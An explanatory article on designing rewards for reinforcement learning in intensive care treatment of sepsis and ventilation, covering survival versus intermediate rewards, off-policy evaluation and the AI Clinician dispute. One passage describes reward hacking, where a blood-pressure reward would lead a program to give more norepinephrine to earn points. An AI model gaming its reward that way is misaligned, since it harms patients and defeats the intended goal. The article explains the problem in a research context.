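# Fine-grained and coarse rewards in reinforcement learning for medical treatment

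## Treatment as a sequence of rewarded decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical scores, called rewards. The program has only these rewards to learn from and is not told which decision was right. Some rewards come long after the decisions that earned them. The program searches for the way of making decisions that earns the highest total reward. Researchers have used the method for games, robots and language models, and also for medicine, where the decisions are drug doses, ventilator settings or the timing of a test.

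A game's rules supply a score, but in medicine a designer has to define the reward. Hospital databases record blood pressures, doses and deaths, but not how well the treatment was going at a given time. The designer can use a coarse reward, which scores only the patient's final outcome, or a fine-grained reward, which also scores events along the way, such as a fall in a blood marker.

### A patient with septic shock

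A hypothetical 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kg comes to intensive care with pneumonia, low blood pressure and kidneys that are starting to fail. She has sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Under the current criteria, described in *Early biomarkers for predicting sepsis-induced shock*, sepsis becomes septic shock when a patient who has had enough fluid still needs vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to keep a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg and still has more than 2 mmol of lactate per litre of blood.

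The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes the international treatment guideline, suggests at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for this patient. It recommends norepinephrine as the first vasopressor. The guideline is much less specific about what to do if her circulation is still poor after that. It allows either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital. Her doctors will revisit both treatments every few hours for days, and researchers hope to improve these loosely guided decisions.

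Three measurements recur in this work. One is mean arterial pressure, which depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the arteries resist it. Doctors use it to judge whether blood is reaching the organs. The guideline's initial target is 65 ± 5 mm Hg, or 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or over.

Lactate builds up in the blood when metabolism is under strain, and the guideline suggests measuring it repeatedly to steer treatment. But it is an imperfect guide. *The Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the campaign's earlier paper on research priorities, notes that lactate can rise without low blood pressure, and that catecholamines, the drug family that includes norepinephrine, can themselves raise it.

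The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse. According to *The SOFA score*, its designers wanted to describe organ failure over time, not predict who would die, though they accepted that any such score must also correlate with mortality. In late 2025, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues published the first update in 30 years in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*. The update keeps six organ systems but changes variables and thresholds. The reinforcement learning studies below use the original score.

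In the original table, which *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* reprints, effective treatment can worsen a patient's score, which matters for any reward built on it. Suppose a patient scores 2 for her lungs, 1 for platelets, 2 for kidneys and 1 for a mean arterial pressure under 70, a total of 6. Her doctor starts a low dose of norepinephrine, as the guideline recommends, and the pressure climbs from 58 to 66. Any dose of norepinephrine adds up to at least 3 cardiovascular points, so her total worsens to 8.

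### States, actions and returns

To turn a patient's care into a reinforcement learning problem, researchers divide time into steps and describe each step by a state, an action and a reward. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, did this for 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, using four-hour steps. The *state* is a summary of the patient at that moment, and theirs had 47 features, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is a pair of doses, one of fluids and one of vasopressors. They sorted each into five levels, the lowest being zero, which gives 25 possible treatments per step.

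The choices of state and actions both affect which treatments a program recommends. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the measurements into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state, four reruns with different random starting points agreed with the first run's treatments only 26% of the time. When they let a program decide only about intubation, it intubated far more than doctors do because it had no other treatment available. The excess disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were added as options.

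The *reward* is a number attached to each step. A *final-outcome reward* is zero at every step until the last, when it is, for example, +100 if the patient survives and -100 if she dies. An *intermediate reward* comes during treatment, usually for a change in a measurement. A *composite reward* is a weighted sum of the two kinds. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the usual practice as mixing short-term rewards based on severity scores with long-term rewards based on survival or recovery time.

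A *policy* is a rule that maps the patient's state to a treatment, or to a probability for each treatment. The clinicians in the records followed some policy too, even if nobody wrote it down, and researchers call it the *behaviour policy*. What a learning program tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over a patient's course:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward 13 steps away is multiplied by 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. A state's *value* is the average return from that state onward under a given policy. Gottesman and colleagues give a way to check such values. Their patients stayed 13 steps on average and 21% died, so the value of the clinicians' policy should be roughly 0.51 × (79 - 21), or about 30 points. If no patients died, the value would be only about 51.

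Discounting also has the side effect of rewarding a policy for merely delaying a death. A death at step 5 subtracts 77 points and a death at step 20 subtracts 36, so delaying it from step 5 to step 20 gains 41 points. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) keeps this effect small by using γ = 0.99 during learning and γ = 1, which means no discount, when scoring the result.

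The value of a treatment decision obeys a relation known as the Bellman equation. In words: the worth of giving this treatment now equals the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted worth of the state it leads to, averaged over the ways the patient might respond and on the assumption that every later decision is the best available. In symbols, with s for the state, a for the action and a prime for the next step:

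Q(s, a) = r + γ × average of [the highest Q(s′, a′) over all a′]

Suppose a dose of norepinephrine brings no reward now, but has a 70% chance of leading to a state worth 70 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth 10. Then Q = 0.95 × (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10) = 49.4. The best policy is to give whichever of the 25 treatments has the highest Q. The equation is useful because it replaces a question about the whole course of treatment with one about a single step, provided the next state's worth is known.

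### Learning from records

It is not known, so a program has to estimate it. A chess program can do so by playing a million games, however badly. Trying out doses on patients in shock would expose them to harm that nobody could justify outside a formal trial, so almost all medical work is *offline*, meaning that the program learns only from recorded cases. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 offline studies in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three tested their models in a prospective human trial, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

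Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, suits this setting since it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. It keeps an estimate of Q for each pair of state and treatment. For every recorded step it compares the old estimate with what the step suggests, and moves part of the way:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × highest Q in the next state - old Q)

Here α is the learning rate, for example 0.1. The term in brackets is the error, which is how far the old estimate is from the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next.

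Suppose this procedure starts with all estimates at zero, gives a reward only for the final outcome, and processes a survivor's 13 decisions in order. The first twelve updates change nothing, because the reward and the estimate for the next state are both zero. Only the last decision's estimate changes, rising from 0 to 10. On the second pass, the twelfth decision's estimate rises by 0.95. The first decision, which may have saved the patient, gets no credit until the thirteenth pass. Working out which of many decisions caused a later outcome is the problem of *credit assignment*. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, say that all-or-nothing rewards at the end make this problem harder and increase the number of cases a program needs. If the designer had also given a one-point reward for an early fall in lactate, the first decision's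 estimate would have changed on the first pass.

When the algorithm then processes a patient who died, its estimate for her last treatment drops to -10. The other 24 treatments in that state were never tried and are still estimated at zero, so the treatment rated best is now one with no evidence to support it. Larger systems estimate Q with a neural network instead of a table, and the network extrapolates values for untried treatments. Riachi and colleagues cite work in which such extrapolation overestimated the returns of untried actions even when the training data came from an optimal policy. Gottesman and colleagues saw this problem in policies learned from patient records, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, and there were no untreated patients to show that doing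 nothing is worse.

According to *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019), the table version of Q-learning is sure to find the best policy if, among other conditions, every treatment occurs in every state infinitely often. No hospital's data can meet this condition, so a common remedy is to exclude treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Sun and Tang use, estimates how likely clinicians were to give each treatment in each state and excludes any treatment whose probability is below a threshold.

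### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

After a program has produced a policy, *off-policy evaluation* estimates how patients would fare under it, again without trying it. The usual method in this field is *weighted importance sampling* (WIS), which gives more weight to the recorded returns of patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done.

For each step of a patient's course, divide the probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians gave it. Multiply these ratios over the whole course to get the patient's weight. The WIS estimate is then the weighted average of the returns. Here are three invented patients with two decisions each and no discounting:

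| Patient | Return | Ratio at step 1 | Ratio at step 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, survived | +100 | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 4 |
| B, died | -100 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, survived | +100 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |

The average return under the clinicians was 33. The weighted sum of the returns is 4 × 100 - 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 400. Plain importance sampling divides this by the number of patients, 3, and gives 133, which is higher than any patient's possible return. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides it by the sum of the weights, 5, and gives 80. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias.

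Nearly all of the large apparent improvement from 33 to 80 comes from patient A. Had she died, the estimate would have been -80. To show this kind of dependence, Sun and Tang report an *effective sample size* next to each WIS score. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 25 / 16.5, so the three patients count as about one and a half equally weighted patients.

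The problem can be worse with real data. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test set, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those 25 were also unusual, with stays of 3.7 steps compared with the usual 13. In one of their comparisons, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy, including the clinicians'. The only patients whose treatment matched it were those whom doctors had left untreated because they were not very ill.

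They attribute part of the problem to the reward. When the only reward is survival, a patient's record counts as evidence about a treatment policy only if her whole sequence of treatments matches what the policy would have chosen. They contrast this with diabetes, where a designer could reward every step at which blood glucose stays in range.

### Four meanings of "fine-grained"

Papers use "fine-grained", "dense" and "coarse" loosely. A reward can be fine on one scale and coarse on another, so it helps to distinguish four scales.

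Most people call a reward fine-grained when it comes at every step rather than once per patient. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, call this property density, and they treat the number of components as a separate way a reward can be fine-grained. They trained language models to answer questions with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Components can also differ in how often they are given. In this study, the relevance reward came after each part of a sentence, the accuracy reward after each sentence, and the completeness reward only once, at the end of the answer.

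Rewards also differ in how many values they can take. A survival reward has only two, and Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, object that it treats all survivors alike, whether they walked out of hospital or left with lasting organ damage. They had a language model read discharge summaries and grade each patient's course from 1 (death after a rapid decline that doctors might have changed) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). This grade has more possible values than survival, but each patient still gets only one. Tan and colleagues then used the grades to train a second model that scores every step, so the final reward is fine-grained in both its values and its frequency.

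The length of the time step is the scale that designers think about least. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps, a convention that spread from the AI Clinician, a 2018 sepsis system. Changing the step length alters the reward even if its formula stays the same. Over 72 hours, a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces a final reward to 83% of its value with four-hour steps and 48% with one-hour steps. A bonus of one point per step can total 18 points with four-hour steps and 72 with one-hour steps. Shorter steps also make evaluation harder because each patient's importance weight becomes a product of more ratios. Among the policies that Sun and Tang compared, effective sample sizes reached more than 350 with eight-hour data but only about 80 with one-hour data. Even so, the policies that performed best and most consistently in their tests had learned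 from one- or two-hour steps.

A single reward rule can be fine on some of the four scales and coarse on others. *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) mentions a rule that gives +1 whenever mean blood pressure lies between 70 and 80. The rule is fine in frequency, since it can give a reward at every step. Its values are as coarse as those of a reward for survival, because it gives either one point or nothing, so a pressure of 69 gets the same reward as a pressure of 40. It has a single component. It would also be fine in time if used with the one-hour steps of Xu and colleagues' own experiments.

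They warn that this rule will likely lead to reward hacking, where a program gains more of the written reward while doing worse on the intended goal, because the rule favours whatever raises blood pressure directly. For example, the septic shock patient's pressure of 66 mm Hg is right where the guideline recommends, but the rule gives no points for it. More norepinephrine would raise her pressure to 71 and earn a point every hour, up to 72 points in three days, compared with the 100 that many designs give for her survival.

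Designers of such a reward must trade off how closely it matches the goal of treatment against how much information it provides. Survival is close to what patients and doctors want, but it provides little information. In a group where 21% die, learning whether a patient lived provides about three quarters of a bit, less than the result of a fair coin toss, and a program has to use that to evaluate 13 decisions with 25 options each. Blood pressure, lactate and organ scores provide information at every step, so the program can tell much sooner which treatment preceded which change. But a drug can change these measures without helping the patient, and Gottesman and colleagues caution that maintaining a particular blood pressure may not correlate strongly with survival.

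## Choosing the final outcome to reward

Survival is closer to the goal of treatment than any other outcome that hospital databases reliably record, and the best-known early systems rewarded only survival. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described one such system, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned doses of fluids and vasopressors from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. It received +100 if a patient was alive after 90 days and -100 if not, with no reward before then.

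The designers sorted patients' four-hourly measurements into 750 states and estimated from the records how often each treatment led from one state to another. They then used policy iteration, which computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to its highest-valued treatment, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The final policy gave less fluid than the patients' doctors had and put more patients on a low dose of vasopressors.

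In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain why they rewarded 90-day survival rather than blood pressure. They cite trials in which better short-term measurements went with worse long-term survival, and say they chose the outcome that "matters to patients".

*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) applied the same ±100 reward to mechanical ventilation. Its system, VentAI, chose among 343 combinations of three ventilator settings: the size of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs after it, and the oxygen concentration. VentAI's estimated return was 83.3, compared with 51.1 for the doctors.

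Those numbers are hard to convert into death rates. Without discounting, a return of 51.1 would mean that 24% of the doctors' patients died, but only 15.8% had died by day 90. Peine and colleagues warn against inferring an exact mortality rate from the return. They also describe two patients who died, so their doctors' treatment scored -100. For the same patients, VentAI's settings scored +96 and +98. A score of +96 implies at least a 98% chance of survival. Nobody treated these two patients with VentAI's settings, so the positive scores are a model's predictions.

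### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the system within months in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. As Komorowski and colleagues summarize the critique in their reply, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the critics' runs. The critics also objected to giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, and wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure.

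In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues fairly point out that the attempted reproduction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They attribute the no-drug policy's high score to the selection of healthier, untreated patients, which Gottesman and colleagues had also seen. They add that the AI Clinician cannot be benefiting from the same effect, because it recommends more vasopressors.

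This last argument is weaker, because a policy can match an unusual set of patients without resembling "no treatment". Gottesman and colleagues, who include Komorowski and two other designers of the AI Clinician, tested a policy that always gives the treatment doctors most often gave in each state. Even that policy matched only 167 of 3,855 test patients from start to finish, and their stays averaged 6 steps instead of 13.

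Further evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients died least often when their doses were close to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment, and got U-shaped curves similar to the AI Clinician's. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce this shape. Komorowski and colleagues concede that their plot is also flawed because it counts a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little as a perfect match.

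The AI Clinician's developers had always described it as a proof of concept that needed prospective testing. Much of the later work has looked at how doctors respond to AI treatment advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) used the AI Clinician's model to build a tool for clinicians and studied whether they accepted its recommendations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scored critical care physicians' choices using experts' quality ratings for a grid of possible treatments. Neither study examined patients' survival.

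### Until when should a death count?

A designer who rewards survival must also choose when to measure it. VentAI used 90-day mortality in MIMIC-III, but its second database, eICU, recorded only deaths in hospital. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) used an even earlier endpoint, counting discharge from intensive care as recovery.

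| Deaths counted until | Patients | Share who died | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge from intensive care | Sepsis, MIMIC-III | 9.6% | Fatemi and colleagues |
| Discharge from hospital | Ventilated, MIMIC-III | 11.1% | Peine and colleagues |
| Discharge from hospital | Ventilated, eICU | 13.2% | Peine and colleagues |
| Day 90 | Ventilated, MIMIC-III | 15.8% | Peine and colleagues |
| Day 90 | Sepsis, MIMIC-III | 21% | Gottesman and colleagues |

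The two MIMIC-III rows for ventilated patients describe the same people. In about 560 of the 11,943 ventilation episodes, the patient left hospital alive but died by day 90. Each of these episodes gets a reward of +100 if the outcome is survival to discharge and -100 if it is survival to day 90. They account for roughly three in ten of the 90-day deaths. The gap between the two sepsis rows is larger, but the researchers selected those groups separately, so the window may not explain all of it.

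The case for a short window is that the reward should depend only on what the policy controls. VentAI sets the ventilator for at most 72 hours, but a 90-day reward also counts deaths in the other 87 days, including those from cancer, a fall at home or an infection caught on another ward. Such deaths make a real effect harder to detect. Suppose a treatment prevents two deaths per 100 patients, all of them in intensive care. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a standard trial would need about 3,100 patients per group if the baseline death rate were 9.6%, and about 6,300 if it were 21%. Peine and colleagues suggest rewarding an outcome tied even more directly to ventilation, such as a lower risk of lung injury.

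Rewarding survival to discharge from intensive care ignores the effects of treatment that appear later. Gottesman and colleagues mention fluid that builds up in the tissues and later damages organs. If a treatment prevents two deaths per 100 patients in intensive care but causes three after discharge, a reward that stops at discharge favours the treatment even though it increases total deaths. More data would only make a program more likely to recommend it. Doctors also decide when to discharge patients, so a patient they move to an ordinary ward to die would count as a recovery.

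So having more patients reduces the noise that the long window adds, but not the bias that the short one adds. That seems a good reason to prefer 90-day mortality where the database records it. A shorter window is easier to defend if the designers also check the finished policy against later deaths.

### What survival leaves out

Tan and colleagues object that a survival reward treats all survivors alike, and their objection applies to both systems. The reward is +100 whether a patient goes home after a week or needs dialysis for the rest of her life. Riachi and colleagues make a similar complaint about length of stay and cost, which an all-or-nothing reward cannot capture.

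A survival reward also ignores nonfatal harm from treatment. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, cite evidence that as many as two thirds of sepsis patients end up with too much fluid, which can flood the lungs. If these patients live, the program still gets the full reward. The reward also ignores how much work the treatment takes. In one of VentAI's two example cases, the doctors changed the ventilator settings 5 times in 72 hours, while VentAI would have changed them 25 times. And if a patient decides against further life support and dies as she wished, the reward counts her death as a failure.

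A designer can grade the outcome and still give the reward only once, as with the five-grade scale that Tan and colleagues took from discharge summaries. But the designer must assign each grade a number, and patients might disagree with the trade-offs those numbers imply. Suppose a good recovery scores +100, survival with lifelong dialysis +40 and death -100. A treatment with an 80% chance of good recovery and a 20% chance of death then averages 60. It ranks above a treatment that guarantees survival on dialysis, which scores 40, even though many patients would refuse to take that risk.

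### One label for sixteen decisions

Liu and colleagues also used a final-outcome reward, +1 for discharge and -1 for death. Their MIMIC-III data contained 21,189 intensive care stays, divided into 335,703 four-hour steps with one decision each. Each stay has only one outcome, so a single reward covers about 16 decisions on average.

Their program had to estimate 6,000 values, one for each of 30 dose combinations in each of 200 states. The records contained an average of 56 decisions per value, but only three or four separate outcomes. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, the same records would contain about one outcome per value.

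The labels are also noisy, because a robust patient may survive poor care and a frail one may die after sixteen good decisions. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* calls the influence of treatment on individual sepsis outcomes "largely unknowable". When 21% of patients die, a ±100 reward has a standard deviation of about 81 points. A decision that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point raises the average reward by 2 points. A researcher would need about 13,300 comparable patients for each option for that difference to reach twice its standard error, which is more than the database has.

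Learning one step at a time, using the Bellman equation, eases the problem. A dose gets credit for the value of the state it leads to, and that value is estimated from all patients who reached that state, whatever treatment they had received before.

This works only if patients in the same state have similar prospects. Suppose one state includes 80 robust patients who received no vasopressor, 76 of whom lived, and 20 frail patients who received one, 12 of whom lived. Survival was 95% without the drug and 60% with it, so the program recommends withholding it from everyone in that state, even though the frail patients might have done worse without it. Liu and colleagues found this bias against aggressive treatment in their own policies. More data of the same kind would not remove it, but they reduced it by building states from the combinations of measurements most strongly related to treatment,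 diagnosis and outcome, which better separated patients in shock from the rest.

The same shortage of labels affects evaluation. If a new policy agrees with the doctors 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, only 2.8% of 16-step courses will match it throughout, or about 108 patients in a test set of 3,855. If there were a reward at step three, the 51% of patients whose treatment matched for three steps could all help to score the policy. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that allow several treatments in each state, because more of the recorded courses then have nonzero weight in the evaluation.

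### Must outcome-only feedback need more data?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, feedback at every step doesn't save much data compared with feedback on the final result alone. The paper was written with language models in mind, whose developers can grade each step of an answer or only its result, but the mathematics covers any series of decisions.

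They assume that every step has a true reward and that the final score is the sum of these rewards. A program that knows only the totals can look for a function that assigns a reward to each state and treatment, such that the sums come as close as possible to the recorded totals. It can then fill in the missing rewards and use any ordinary offline method. For a given policy, the error that this adds to the estimated return is at most a constant times

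H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded courses, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of state and treatment, of how often the new policy would reach a combination to how often the clinicians did.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps rather than whole courses of treatment. Suppose at each of 16 steps the new policy picks a treatment that doctors chose half the time, and the choice does not affect which states follow. Then C is 2, while the same ratio for a whole course is 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

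The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and treatment, not on how the patient got there. This limits how far the fitted function can overrate early decisions and underrate late ones while still getting the totals right. If patients reach the same middle state by many routes, errors that vary before that state cannot consistently cancel the errors after it, because the route doesn't affect what follows, so some totals will be visibly wrong. Only a constant error can go undetected, and it would also cancel under the new policy.

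The Markov assumption is doubtful for patient records. Liu and colleagues point out that two patients with identical measurements can be in very different condition if only one of them has had treatment, so they added the previous 12 hours of treatment to the state. Adding the entire history would satisfy the assumption, but then hardly any two patients would share a state, and C would grow towards the ratio for whole courses of treatment. Jia and colleagues note this problem for language models, where the state contains all the preceding text.

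C is infinite where doctors never gave a treatment that the new policy recommends. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. If a policy always gives that treatment and reaches the state as often as the doctors did, the ratio is about 20 at 5%, and higher in the other 237 states. The bound on the number of patients also grows with the cube of H, so going from 8 steps to 16 multiplies it by eight. Learning that is "no harder, up to polynomial factors" can therefore still require more patients than any hospital has.

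Jia and colleagues also assume that the same state and treatment always bring the same reward, but two patients who look alike on the last day may have different outcomes. This is probably the least serious mismatch. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) allow for random outcomes and reach a similar conclusion for programs that gather new data as they learn. They find that, with good coverage, outcome-only feedback is nearly as efficient as feedback at every step.

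But they also constructed a two-step problem in which feedback on the outcome alone is far worse. The reward in that problem depends on d features, and the number of trials needed grows roughly with d² when there is feedback at both steps, but exponentially with d when there is feedback only on the outcome. So there is no general guarantee in either direction.

The theory compares outcome rewards with *true* step rewards, meaning ones that add up to the outcome, but hospitals don't have such step rewards. A fall in lactate, for example, is a separate measurement, and repeated falls do not add up to survival. Whether rewarding those falls helps has to be tested in experiments such as medR's comparison of policies trained on different rewards.

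### Learning which treatments to avoid

Fatemi and colleagues kept the final outcome as their only reward and used the data to identify treatments to avoid, rather than the best treatment. This is easier because warning against a treatment requires only evidence that patients who receive it in a given state tend to die, while recommending the best of 25 treatments requires good evidence about all of them.

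They define a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method, dead-end discovery, trains two neural networks on the same records. One network's reward is -1 for a death and zero otherwise. The other's is +1 for a recovery and zero otherwise. Neither uses a discount, which gives the values a direct meaning as probabilities. If Q_D(s, a) is the true best value under the first reward, then -Q_D(s, a) is the lowest risk of death that remains after treatment a, assuming the best possible care from then on. In a dead end, Q_D is -1 for all 25 treatments. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is suitably cautious if the probability π(s, a) with which it chooses a treatment never exceeds the remaining chance of survival:

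π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A treatment that leads to death or a dead end 80% of the time can then have at most a 20% chance of being chosen.

They tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Twenty-four hours before death, the networks flagged more than 12% of the treatments the dying patients received, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Of the patients who died, 32.6% stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. On average, the values began to drop 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, which might give doctors time to change the treatment.

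The method has one clear advantage over searching for the best treatment. The networks tend to overrate rarely tried treatments, which can lead an ordinary policy to choose them recklessly. In this method, the same error makes patients look easier to save than they are, so it usually results in a missed warning.

A red flag does not prove that a patient has reached a dead end, because the first network's threshold of -0.25 corresponds to a 25% risk of death. The definition of death also includes patients whom doctors took off life support and patients who asked for treatment to stop. If doctors gave up on everyone with a certain pattern of measurements, that pattern would always be fatal in the records, and the networks would learn to classify it as a dead end even if further treatment could have saved some of those patients. The clinical notes that Fatemi and colleagues cite as confirmation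 include a discussion of moving a patient to "comfort measures only", which is consistent with both a true dead end and a decision to stop treatment that might have worked. The researchers had not tested the method at a second hospital, and they warn that nobody should use it on its own to deny a patient treatment.

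## Writing intermediate rewards from clinical measurements

Most designers deal with the shortage of outcomes by also rewarding changes in measurements. However, Riachi and colleagues judge a reward based on survival alone to be simpler and less prone to misspecification than one based on SOFA scores. A designer who adds measurements has to decide how many points each change is worth, and the formulas have side effects that are easy to miss without working through an example.

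### Organ failure and lactate

A much-copied formula comes from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They took 17,898 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III and divided their records into four-hour steps, from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. At every step except the last, the reward is

r = -0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] - 0.125 × (change in SOFA) - 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

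The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. At the last step the reward is +15 if the patient survived and -15 if she died.

The function tanh maps any number into the range from -1 to 1. It is nearly linear for small inputs and flattens out for large ones: tanh(0.25) is 0.24, tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(3) is 0.995. Raghu and colleagues used it because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average change, and they wanted to limit the lactate term to 2 points per step.

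Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 7 in four hours and her lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol per litre. The SOFA term is -0.125 × (-1) = 0.125, and the lactate term is -2 × tanh(-1) ≈ 1.52. The reward for the step is about 1.65, and 92% of it comes from lactate.

So a fall of one unit in lactate earns the same reward as a fall of about 12 points in SOFA. Twelve points is the difference between three healthy organ systems and three that have failed completely. It is hard to believe that any doctor would accept this weighting, and the paper doesn't argue for it. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients, and they say they chose this one to keep the intermediate rewards small enough not to outweigh the final one.

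The weights reduce one problem with SOFA. When the patient in septic shock started norepinephrine, her score rose from 6 to 8 although her blood pressure had improved. Under this formula, the rise lowers the reward for her doctor's decision by 0.25 points, and a fall in lactate of only 0.13 over the same four hours is enough to offset that. But the reward then depends almost entirely on lactate, which catecholamines such as norepinephrine can raise.

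The tanh caps the reward for each step but not the total, so a slow recovery can earn more than a fast one. If lactate falls from 8 to 2 in a single step, the reward is 2.0. If it falls by one unit in each of six steps, the total is 9.1, more than half of the reward for survival. The slower fall earns over four times as much for the same final lactate, so the intermediate rewards can change which policy is best.

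The timing of blood tests matters for the same reason. Researchers often fill gaps in the records by carrying the last measurement forward. Suppose a patient's lactate falls by one unit in each of three steps. If a nurse measures it every time, the rewards add up to 4.6. If she measures it only at the end, the record shows one fall of three units and the reward is 2.0, even though the patient's course and treatment are identical.

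The term for an unchanged score is the weakest part of the reward. Raghu and colleagues write that a good reward should penalize high SOFA scores, but theirs gives the same penalty of 0.025 whether a patient's score stays at 20 or at 1. A score that rises from 8 to 9 and falls back to 8 receives no net penalty, while a score that stays at 8 for those two steps receives a penalty of 0.05.

Later studies have reused all or part of the formula. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and Singh, 2018) kept all the coefficients but changed the learning method. Tan and colleagues compare their own reward with standard ones, including a variant of the formula for which they cite four earlier studies. The variant replaces the penalty for an unchanged score with a penalty on tanh(number of organ systems that score above zero). This penalizes organ failure at every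 step, but tanh flattens so early that the penalty for one affected organ system is 76% of the penalty for six.

In *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2025) dropped the lactate term and kept only the change in SOFA. Each one-point rise in SOFA subtracts 0.3 from the reward, and the final reward is +50 for survival at 28 days or -50 for death. One SOFA point equals 0.6% of the final reward, close to the 0.8% in the sepsis formula. Without the lactate term, the final outcome dominates, since even a fall from the worst possible SOFA score to zero would add only 7.2 to the reward, compared with a difference of 100 between survival and death.

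### Predicted risk of death

A designer can avoid choosing a weight for each measurement by letting a statistical model choose them. The model learns from past patients to predict the probability of death, f, from the current measurements, and the reward is the fall in predicted risk over the step. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea for sepsis. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, give the formula as

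r = log(f / (1 - f)) - log(f′ / (1 - f′))

where f′ is the predicted risk at the next step. The quantity f / (1 - f) is the odds of death. Peng and colleagues chose the logarithm of the odds because the predicted probabilities themselves varied over a fairly narrow range. Across more than 186,000 steps, their rewards lay between -3 and 3.

Liu and colleagues used the plain difference in probability, f - f′, and added it to their final reward of ±1. The choice between the two formulas determines which patients matter most:

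| Predicted risk of death | Reward from log-odds | Reward from plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 30% to 20% | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Falls from 2% to 1% | 0.70 | 0.01 |

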